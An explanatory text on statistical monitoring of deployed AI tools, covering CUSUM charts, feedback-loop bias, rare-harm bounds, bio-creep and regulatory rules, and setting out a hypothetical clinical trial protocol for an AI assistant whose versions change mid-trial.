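A team that checks results every week needs a rule for when to investigate. A control chart plots a running measure of performance against a limit and raises an alarm when the measure first crosses it. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, treat this monitoring as a hypothesis test that continues over time. The null hypothesis is that the system still performs as expected, and the team chooses the limit to control the chance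 of a false alarm.

One common type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable in any single week. Suppose a site does 100 tasks a week with version B and expects 10 errors. The team tolerates 2 more and keeps a running total:

new total = old total + errors this week − 12, or 0 if the result is negative

It investigates if the total exceeds 8.

| Week | Errors | Running total |
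|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 (alarm) |

An alarm set to go off only when a single week had more than 19 errors (three standard deviations above 10) would have missed this rise. With the CUSUM settings above, a site whose true error rate stayed at 10% would have a false alarm once every few years on average. If the rate rose to 15%, the alarm would typically come after about four weeks. Lowering the limit would make the alarm go off sooner but cause more false alarms.

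An alarm shows that performance has probably changed, but the cause could be an update, new staff or harder cases. Marking release dates on the chart makes it easier to see whether the total began to climb after an update. The team should not reset the expected error rate to the latest average after each release, because a series of small declines would then never raise an alarm.

### Why a useful tool can look inaccurate

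The charts in the previous example count errors, which is straightforward if someone can check each task. Measuring a prediction tool's accuracy is harder, because people act on its warnings and change the outcomes it predicted.

Suppose a tool warns that 100 patients are likely to be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Without extra care, 40 of them would return, so the tool's positive predictive value, the share of warnings that prove correct, would be 40%. If clinicians respond by giving all 100 patients a follow-up appointment and this prevents half of the readmissions, only 20 return. The measured value falls to 20% because the warnings led to care that kept patients out of hospital.

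An update can look worse for the same reason. Suppose versions B and C warn about the same 100 patients, but clinicians act on 50% of B's warnings and 90% of C's, perhaps because C explains its reasons. If clinicians choose which warnings to follow without regard to risk, 30 patients return with B and 22 with C. C's measured predictive value is lower (22% compared with 30%), although it prevents 18 readmissions and B prevents 10.

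Feng and colleagues (2023) use readmissions as their main example. They explain that the bias is in the opposite direction for negative predictive value, the share of "low risk" predictions that prove correct. This can happen when clinicians recognise and treat some of the patients the tool wrongly labels low-risk, so those mistakes never appear in the data.

Accuracy measured only among patients who got no extra care can be misleading, because most of these patients have low predicted risk and the mix changes as clinicians come to trust the tool more or less. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore monitor whether untreated patients with a given predicted risk have the outcome as often as predicted. They use a version of the CUSUM chart whose limits adjust as the mix of patients changes.

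The method works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The second is that any bias caused by clinicians using information the analyst lacks stays constant. For example, if clinicians treat the sicker patients among those with a predicted risk of 30%, the untreated ones might have an actual risk of 25%. If that figure later rises to 32% and the bias has not changed, the risk among all patients with that prediction has also risen by 7 points. An update could break the second condition by changing how clinicians choose whom to treat.

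Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations. In one, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model became less accurate mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting clinicians, because few high-risk patients remained untreated. When accuracy fell as much for low-risk patients as for high-risk ones, the clinicians' trust made little difference.

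Retraining the model also delayed alarms. After a large change in patients' risks, the median delay was 80 patients. After a smaller change, the chance of any alarm fell below 50%, often because retraining had already corrected the predictions. On real data, a fixed model for predicting nausea after surgery set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed accurate. According to the 2022 paper, however, a team must not use the same patients' data both to retrain a model and to check it.

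The team can measure the tool's accuracy more directly by hiding its warnings from clinicians for a randomly chosen holdback group of patients. The warnings then cannot change those patients' care, but the team can still record the predictions and compare them with what happens. Comparing the holdback group with the other patients also shows whether people do better with the warnings, which is the more important question. This design is acceptable only when withholding the warnings is ethical.

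### Rare harms and the rule of three

A version that has served 3,000 people without a serious injury may still be dangerous. If each person has the same risk p, independently of the others, the chance of no injuries among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

highest plausible risk = 3 / n

If no injuries are seen among 3,000 people, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk of injury at about 1 in 1,000. At that risk, we would expect three injuries, but there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

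The rule assumes the team would learn of every injury. If staff report only one injury in ten, no reports among 3,000 people is compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 100.

Frequent updates make the problem worse by dividing users among versions. Suppose the 3,000 people used five versions, with 600 on each. Pooling all of them gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the average risk across the five versions, but the limit for any one version is 3/600, or 1 in 200.

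To apply the pooled limit to the current version, the team has to assume that this version's risk is no higher than the average across the pooled versions. This is more plausible if the updates didn't change the likely source of harm. If the main danger is that staff overlook a badly placed warning, pooling versions with the same interface may be reasonable even though their models differ. But a new model needs its own evidence if the danger is that it suggests a wrong dose. The versions must also have served similar people. If the provider released some of them only to low-risk clinics, the absence of recorded harm there would be a poor guide to the risk in an intensive care unit.

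Comparing the risks of two versions takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1 to 2 injuries per 1,000 people, a team needs about 23,500 people on each version. Teams can learn sooner from near misses, such as wrong doses that a pharmacist catches, because these are more common. But an update that makes errors harder to spot could reduce the number of recorded near misses while increasing injuries.

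### Gradual decline through successive approvals

Regulators and companies often accept an update that may be slightly worse than the current version, especially if it is cheaper or better in some other way. The largest loss they will accept is called the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is 1 percentage point and they compare each update only with the version before it, ten updates could add up to a loss of 10 points.

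In the running example, people make errors in 10% of tasks with version B and 16% without the tool. If each later version adds 1 percentage point, the error rate reaches 17% with the seventh update. People then make more errors with the tool than without it, even though every update passed its test.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update had to improve one of these and lose no more than 5 points on the other.

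In one simulation, the developer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In a second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version; the results for specificity were similar.

| Approval rule | Proposals get gradually worse | Proposals improve, then fall and rise |
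|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposal with the original largely prevented the decline in the first simulation. In the second, it allowed later gains to be lost, because a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still beat a weak original. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. Their rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds.

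This protection slows down good updates. In another simulation, every proposal was a large improvement on the current version. Sensitivity ended at about 80% under both rules, but its average over the simulation was 75.3% with the stricter rule and 77.1% with the comparison with the latest version.

The guarantee also assumes that the versions' relative performance stays fairly stable. In the simulations where it kept changing, the stricter rule approved versions that were worse on average. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies this problem.

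Feng and colleagues studied software that regulators judge by its accuracy, not by its effect on patients. To compare accuracy, a team can run the original and the new version on the same recent cases, provided that the original is still available and users' reactions have not distorted the outcomes. Comparing the new version's score with the original's score from years ago would mix the effect of the updates with the effect of changes in the cases. To compare effects on patients, some people have to keep using the original. If the provider has retired it, a group without the tool can serve as a fixed standard.

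### AI systems that analyse data

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, October 2026) applies a related idea to AI agents that use statistical tests to decide, for example, whether two drug products deliver the same amount of a substance to the body or whether a company should launch a new feature. An update can change how often such an agent reports an effect that does not exist. The paper cites a benchmark on which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised an agent's false positive rate from 8.2% to 78%.

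Before release, the method freezes each version and runs it on newly simulated datasets with no true effect. A version passes only if an upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is below a fixed threshold in every scenario. With a 5% target, the threshold is about 4.5%.

Testing many updates would eventually let a bad one through by luck, so the method divides a fixed error budget among them. The share that goes to update r is

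6 / (π² × r²)

The first update gets 61% of the budget, the second 15% and the third 7%. The shares never add up to more than 100%, however many updates follow. In the paper's examples, the chance of ever releasing a version above the threshold is at most 0.5%.

Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 propose ten successive updates to each of two agents and repeated the process 20 times. False positive rates reached 9.8% for the drug comparisons and 18.3% for the product launches without the checks, but stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4% with them. The agents kept 82% and 96% of the power they would have had if the best valid updates had always been chosen.

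This setting is much easier than monitoring harm to users. Researchers can simulate as many datasets as they need and know the right answer in each, whereas a hospital has to wait for patients' outcomes and usually cannot tell what would have happened with another version. The guarantee also covers only false positives in scenarios like the simulated ones. A monitoring team can still do as these researchers do and judge every version against the same fixed standard, using new test data for each update.

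### US and EU rules on updates and monitoring

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can get permission for some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a framework for such changes in 2019 and later finalised guidance on these plans, according to *Beyond the Algorithm*, an account of the rules by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

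Under the 2019 proposal, a company would submit a plan containing a list of expected changes and a protocol for ensuring that they were acceptable. Once the FDA had approved the plan, the company could release the listed changes without a separate review of each. In Fosset and colleagues' sepsis example, the plan covers a minor recalibration but not a major change to the model's architecture. Feng and colleagues pointed out that the proposal did not specify how to decide which updates to accept. A company should therefore state in its protocol whether it will compare updates with the latest version, the original or all approved versions.

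The FDA's recent work on the real-world performance of AI devices has been largely consultation and research. On 30 September 2025, it asked for comments on how to measure that performance, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The agency also has research projects on detecting changes in data and on monitoring models across sites.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The law firm Katten says the paper raises the issue that manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own, which matters when another company supplies the foundation model and can change it. Comments were due by 19 October. AI is also among the agency's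 guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

In December 2026, ECRI announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the method, but he gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management. He also said that ECRI's incident reporting network had begun to receive reports about AI.

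Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. A provider must have a written plan and must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act does not require a control group, so a provider could meet this duty without learning whether an update improved outcomes.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, the main duties for high-risk AI would start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and education, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Providers should check their deadlines in the current text of the Act, because summaries of the 2024 version may be out of date.

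## Writing a trial protocol that allows for updates

A trial team can use its protocol to plan for updates to the AI system, much as makers of AI medical devices use change control plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that these plans describe the expected changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

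The protocol below is for a hypothetical twelve-month trial, in 20 clinics, of an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about a medicine they have just started. The outcome is whether a patient makes a medication error, such as taking the wrong dose, in the first 14 days. The error rates come from the running example. The trial starts with version A, and the provider expects to replace the model twice, creating versions B and C.

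### The primary estimand and the arms

The clinics' owner has to decide whether to subscribe to the assistant under a contract that lets the provider update it. The primary estimand is therefore the effect of offering every eligible patient the current version, compared with offering no one the assistant. It is the difference in the share of eligible patients who would make an error under each policy, averaged over 48 weeks of enrolment, with every week weighted equally regardless of how many patients enrol. "Current" means the newest version the trial has opened, so holding version B back for a month would test a slightly more cautious policy than installing each update on release.

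The effect of each update is a secondary estimand. It would be the primary one if the clinics already had the assistant and only needed to decide whether to install updates. The trial could then omit the no-assistant group.

Software randomises patients within each clinic, in three 16-week stages. In stage 1, patients get either version A of the assistant or no assistant. Stage 2 adds version B. Stage 3 closes A to new patients and adds version C, so that B and C run at the same time. The software splits new patients equally among the open arms, and every clinic runs every open version, so differences between clinics don't bias the comparisons.

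Patients keep their assigned version for 14 days, so the team needs version A until week 34 and version B until week 50. The team should get these dates in writing, because an ordinary notice period may be much shorter. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study.

The protocol also needs rules for updates that don't arrive on schedule. If B arrives early, the team holds it until week 17. If B is late, stage 1 continues, and the team drops stage 3 if too few weeks remain to recruit enough patients for it. If the provider withdraws A early, the software divides new patients between B and no assistant. The team must then estimate the first update's effect by comparing A and B separately with controls, which is less precise and requires a stronger assumption.

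### Choosing a design

This design suits a team that can run two versions at once and see outcomes within weeks. The table shows which designs from earlier sections suit other circumstances.

| Control over versions | Speed of updates | Sites | Delay of outcomes | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team can pin one version throughout | Any, if the team can decline them | Any number | Short enough that the version is still available when results arrive | Freeze the version |
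| Team can run old and new versions together | Every few months | One large site, or several that each run all versions | Days to weeks | Open an arm for each new version |
| Team owns the product | Weekly or faster | One online service | Minutes to days | Release updates at random, with a holdback |
| Each site can run either version, but only one at a time | Slower than two trial periods | Many | Shorter than a period | Crossover |
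| Team decides only when each site starts | Slower than one step | Many | Shorter than a step | Stepped wedge, with one wave waiting until the end |
| None | Any | Any number | Any | Tool against no tool, with dated logs and a mixed-version effect |
| Team can run the new model on an earlier trial's records | After that trial has ended | Sites similar to the earlier ones | Months to years | Reuse old records and recruit where the versions disagree |

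A long delay in measuring the outcome causes less trouble if people use the system only briefly. If the outcome here were a hospital admission within six months, patients would still use the assistant for only 14 days, and the provider could retire the versions on the same dates. The results would arrive about half a year later, when the clinics might no longer be able to buy C.

### How many patients the trial needs

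The update effects determine the size of this trial. In period 2 of the running example, 14% of people make errors with version A and 10% with version B. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level,

people per arm = 7.85 × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.04² ≈ 1,030

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the desired power. The term in brackets is the chance variation in the two error rates, and 0.04 is the difference between them. The two arms need about 2,060 people in total.

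If the versions did not overlap, the team would have to compare A with its controls in period 1, compare B with its controls in period 2, and subtract. The answer is again 4 points, since (16 − 10) − (20 − 18) = 4, but all four error rates now contribute chance variation:

people per group = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.16 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.04² ≈ 2,610

The four groups need a total of about 10,400 people. Each group is 2.5 times as large as before and there are twice as many groups, so the total is five times as large. If all four error rates were equal, the total would be four times as large, which matches a rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* for testing whether an effect differs between conditions. Even with 10,400 people, the indirect comparison assumes that A would have prevented 2 errors per hundred in period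 2.

If each clinic enrols 11 patients a week, a 16-week stage brings in 3,520 patients, or about 1,173 in each of three arms. If 10% never report an outcome, 1,056 remain in each arm, just above the 1,030 needed. The main comparison, between the current version and no assistant, uses all three stages and has an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of about 2.3 points.

These figures apply because the software randomises individual patients. If the assistant advised clinicians instead, the team would probably randomise clinicians. If each clinician had 30 patients in each stage, and the outcomes of patients with the same clinician had a correlation of 0.02, each arm would need about 1,630 patients.

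### Grading updates in advance

US law already sorts changes to medical devices under trial by how significant they are. *Supplemental applications*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a sponsor to get approval before making a significant change to a device's design or basic principles of operation. The sponsor may make smaller changes in response to what it learns during the trial if it notifies the FDA within five working days. It can report minor changes to monitoring procedures or labelling in its annual report. To protect a participant in an emergency, the sponsor may depart from the plan and report it afterwards.

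The FDA's *Changes or Modifications During the Conduct of a Clinical Investigation* (2001) explains how to decide whether a change to the device needs prior approval or only notice. The sponsor starts with a risk analysis. If the change introduces a new type of risk, the sponsor must ask for approval. Otherwise, the sponsor must finish testing the change before making it. For example, a sponsor may alter the diameter of a catheter if tests show that fluid still flows at the intended rate. The FDA complains in the guidance that many sponsors sent only a promise to test.

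The legal grades are a poor guide to whether a change will affect a trial's results. The FDA does not require prior approval for a change meant to significantly improve effectiveness if the design does not change significantly, but for an analyst, that kind of change most needs its own trial arm. The guidance also lists a pacemaker's new default mode among changes that needed only a notice. In software, a new default can matter a great deal, as Claude Code users found when Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort.

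This protocol therefore grades updates by their likely effect on the outcome. If the assistant legally counts as an investigational device, the US rules also require approval for adding patients or sites, so the original application should include the later arms and their maximum sizes.

| Grade | Examples | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log only | A corrected spelling on a help page; a security patch that leaves answers unchanged | Record the change and continue | Engineer |
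| 2. Test offline | An edited system prompt; new reference documents; an unexplained change in the nightly test answers | Test before release, or at once if the change is already live | Change panel |
| 3. Open a new arm | A new model; a redesigned interface; any edit that fails the grade 2 test | Pin the old version and open an arm at the next stage | Change panel |
| 4. Stop | Dangerous advice that patients could follow; loss of every tested version | Switch off the affected versions that day and stop enrolment | Any clinic's lead pharmacist can stop; the safety board decides whether to restart |

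The offline test uses 400 questions that patients asked during a pilot. Two pharmacists, who don't know which version wrote which answer, judge whether the old and new advice differ in substance. The team first runs the pinned version twice and compares its answers. Suppose 3% differ. The protocol then allows an edit to proceed as grade 2 if no more than 20 answers (5%) differ and none is dangerous. An edit that changes nothing has about a 1% chance of failing, while one that raises the share to 8% would nearly always fail.

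Each test compares the edited assistant with the version from when its arm opened, so that small edits cannot add up unnoticed. Mohr and colleagues also advise judging changes as a whole, and recommend releasing small improvements in sets. Here, grade 2 edits go out together on the first Monday of each month, in every arm that uses the edited component.

### Making decisions without seeing the results

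The change panel consists of an engineer, a pharmacist, a patient and a statistician who does not analyse the trial. Its members see release notes, offline tests and records of how patients use the assistant, but not outcomes broken down by trial arm. They have three working days to grade an update and must record their reasons.

Decisions based on usage records can still be wrong. Mohr and colleagues point out that investigators often have no clear expectations beforehand, so they judge a tool's use against what they believe they would have expected. The protocol therefore states in advance that at least 70% of patients should ask at least one question within three days. If fewer do, the panel reviews the assistant.

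Before approving an edit, the panel answers several questions adapted from Mohr and colleagues. How will it know whether the edit worked? Could the edit introduce another explanation for a successful result? Would leaving the assistant unchanged make the findings less useful to other clinics? For example, daily reminders to take the medicine could reduce errors even if the assistant's answers were useless, so a team that wants to add them should either test them in a new version with its own arm or send the same reminders to the control group.

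The safety board sees outcomes by arm on planned dates, with stopping boundaries fixed in advance. It can close an arm but doesn't suggest edits. The panel inevitably learns something about the results when an arm closes, so the board announces the decision without giving figures.

### The primary analysis and its checks

The analysis groups patients by assigned version, whether or not they opened the assistant. For each stage s, the analyst subtracts the current version's error rate from the control group's within each clinic and averages the differences, giving dₛ. Then

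policy effect = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

where wₛ is the stage's share of the 48 weeks, or one third if the trial keeps to its timetable. The standard error is the square root of the sum of wₛ² × SEₛ², where SEₛ is the standard error of dₛ. Suppose the trial finds these error rates, with the first two stages as in the running example.

| Stage | No assistant | Previous version | Current version | Errors prevented per hundred patients by the current version |
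|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | 18% (A) | 2 |
| 2 | 16% | 14% (A) | 10% (B) | 6 |
| 3 | 16% | 10% (B) | 9% (C) | 7 |

The policy effect is (2 + 6 + 7) / 3, or 5 errors prevented per hundred patients, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 6.6. Each update effect is the previous version's error rate minus the current version's, both measured in the same stage.

The protocol also lists the sensitivity analyses in advance. One changes the weights given to the stages. Weighting them by the number of patients in the two groups reduces the effect to 4.6, because stage 1 divides its patients between fewer arms and so gets more weight. Using only the latest stage raises the effect to 7. Another analysis estimates the effect on patients who actually used the assistant. If 80% of those offered it used it, and the offer alone made no difference to the rest, that effect is 5 / 0.8, or about 6.3.

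A third analysis deals with missing outcomes. With 10% of outcomes missing from each group, the benefit would disappear only if patients missing from the assistant group made errors 45 percentage points more often than those missing from the control group. The analyst also leaves out each clinic in turn and repeats the main analysis with a regression that uses earlier controls. If the nightly questions reveal a silent update, the analyst splits the affected arm at that date and reports the results for each period.

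### A model results statement

A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that published accounts of AI studies often fail to show whether participants had a day or a week for the task. For a changing system, readers also need to know which version people used, when and where. The results of this trial might read:

> Between 4 January and 5 December 2027, 10,560 patients starting a new medicine enrolled at 20 clinics. Assignment to the current version of the assistant, rather than to no assistant, prevented 5.0 medication errors per hundred patients within 14 days (95% interval 3.4 to 6.6). This estimate gives each week equal weight. The current version was A until 25 April, B from 26 April to 15 August, and C from 16 August. Among patients who enrolled in the same weeks, B prevented 4.0 more errors per hundred than A (1.2 to 6.8), and C prevented 1.0 more than B (−1.5 to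 3.5). Every clinic ran every open version with the same settings. The appendix lists the clinics, each version's full model identifier, prompt and settings, and the date and grade of every change. These results do not cover later versions or other settings.

The figures for C don't show whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than B. Detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 patients per arm, so the clinics should expect to make some update decisions without such evidence. The last sentence follows the example of Fang and colleagues, who limit their findings on TrialGPT 2.0 to the configurations and trial lists they used.

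### How the protocol compares with the 2026 guidelines

None of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is mainly about versions of the AI system. The paper's advice to pin versions and its warning about silent updates appear outside the guidelines. Guideline 29 lists changes to the AI system among many possible subjects for sensitivity analysis. Under the framework, studies should also disclose the model, version, settings and prompts. A team could follow all of this and still have no plan for handling an update during the trial.

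The medical checklists leave a similar gap. The SPIRIT-AI item on versions, in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, covers only which version the trial will use, whether earlier studies used the same one, and what changed between versions. It does not require plans for handling model updates, although SPIRIT-AI does require them according to the 2026 paper. Liu and colleagues explain that CONSORT-AI covers changes during the trial, but only in the final report.

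The protocol follows the 2026 guidelines by registering its plan beforehand, choosing one primary outcome, comparing people by assigned group and setting stopping rules. It departs from them on two points. Guideline 9 sets a significance level of 0.005 for planning sample sizes, which would raise the number needed per arm from 1,030 to about 1,750. Stages 2 and 3 alone would then take 53 weeks. Guideline 1 allows a looser threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. This trial only just meets that condition.

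Guideline 14 recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled. That would isolate the effect of the AI, but the clinics are deciding whether to buy the whole product, so the control group should get ordinary care. The same reasoning supports testing a new model and a new interface together if the provider will only supply them together.

The table separates the protocol's established elements from its proposals.

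| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| Registration, one primary outcome, comparison by assigned group, independent safety board | Established practice |
| Naming the version in the protocol and the report | Established standard for medical AI, though many reports fall short |
| Grading changes by whether they need approval | US law for devices under trial |
| Adding arms with concurrent controls | Established for drugs, adapted here for software updates |
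| Hiding control results from the people who change the software | Proposed by Mohr and colleagues in 2015 |
| A results sentence with fixed slots | Proposed in the 2026 guidelines; version dates and update effects added here |
| Grades based on likely effect on outcomes, the 400-question test, the change panel's rules, the fallback rules | Proposed here and untested |

According to the paper, nobody has yet piloted the 2026 guidelines as a set or checked whether following them improves research.

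### A minimum version for small teams

Few teams can enrol 10,560 patients. A trial with 55 people in each of two groups, the median size of the studies that Paskov and colleagues covered, has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if errors fall from 20% to about 3%. A team running a trial that small has no realistic chance of measuring the effect of an update and should not pay for the extra arms, the panel or the monthly releases.

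*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that some teams may find its guidelines hard to meet, but argues against a reduced version because the guidelines depend on one another. For instance, planning to compare subgroups is of little use without enough participants. It recommends making the guidelines easier to follow with templates, sample-size calculators and training. The argument against a reduced version is weaker for version records, because a dated log is just as accurate in a trial of 50 people as in one of 10,000, and researchers can use it in a later meta-analysis to match the result to the right version.

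A small team could manage with five rules:

1. Pin one version, and check that its earliest retirement date falls after the last participant will have finished using it.
2. Record the participant number, site, time, full model identifier and prompt hash for every output.
3. Run 20 fixed test questions every week, after running them several times at the start to see how much the answers vary by chance.
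4. Change nothing during the trial except to remove a demonstrable danger, and have someone who hasn't seen the results confirm the danger.
5. Name the version, dates and sites in the sentence that reports the main result. If the version changed, report the overall effect first, followed by the results before and after the change.

The team can follow the second and third rules with a spreadsheet and a scheduled script, though twenty questions can reveal only large changes in the system. If the provider will not pin a version, the team can still randomise people to the tool or no tool, keep the other four rules, and report the effect of the mix of versions in use during the trial dates.
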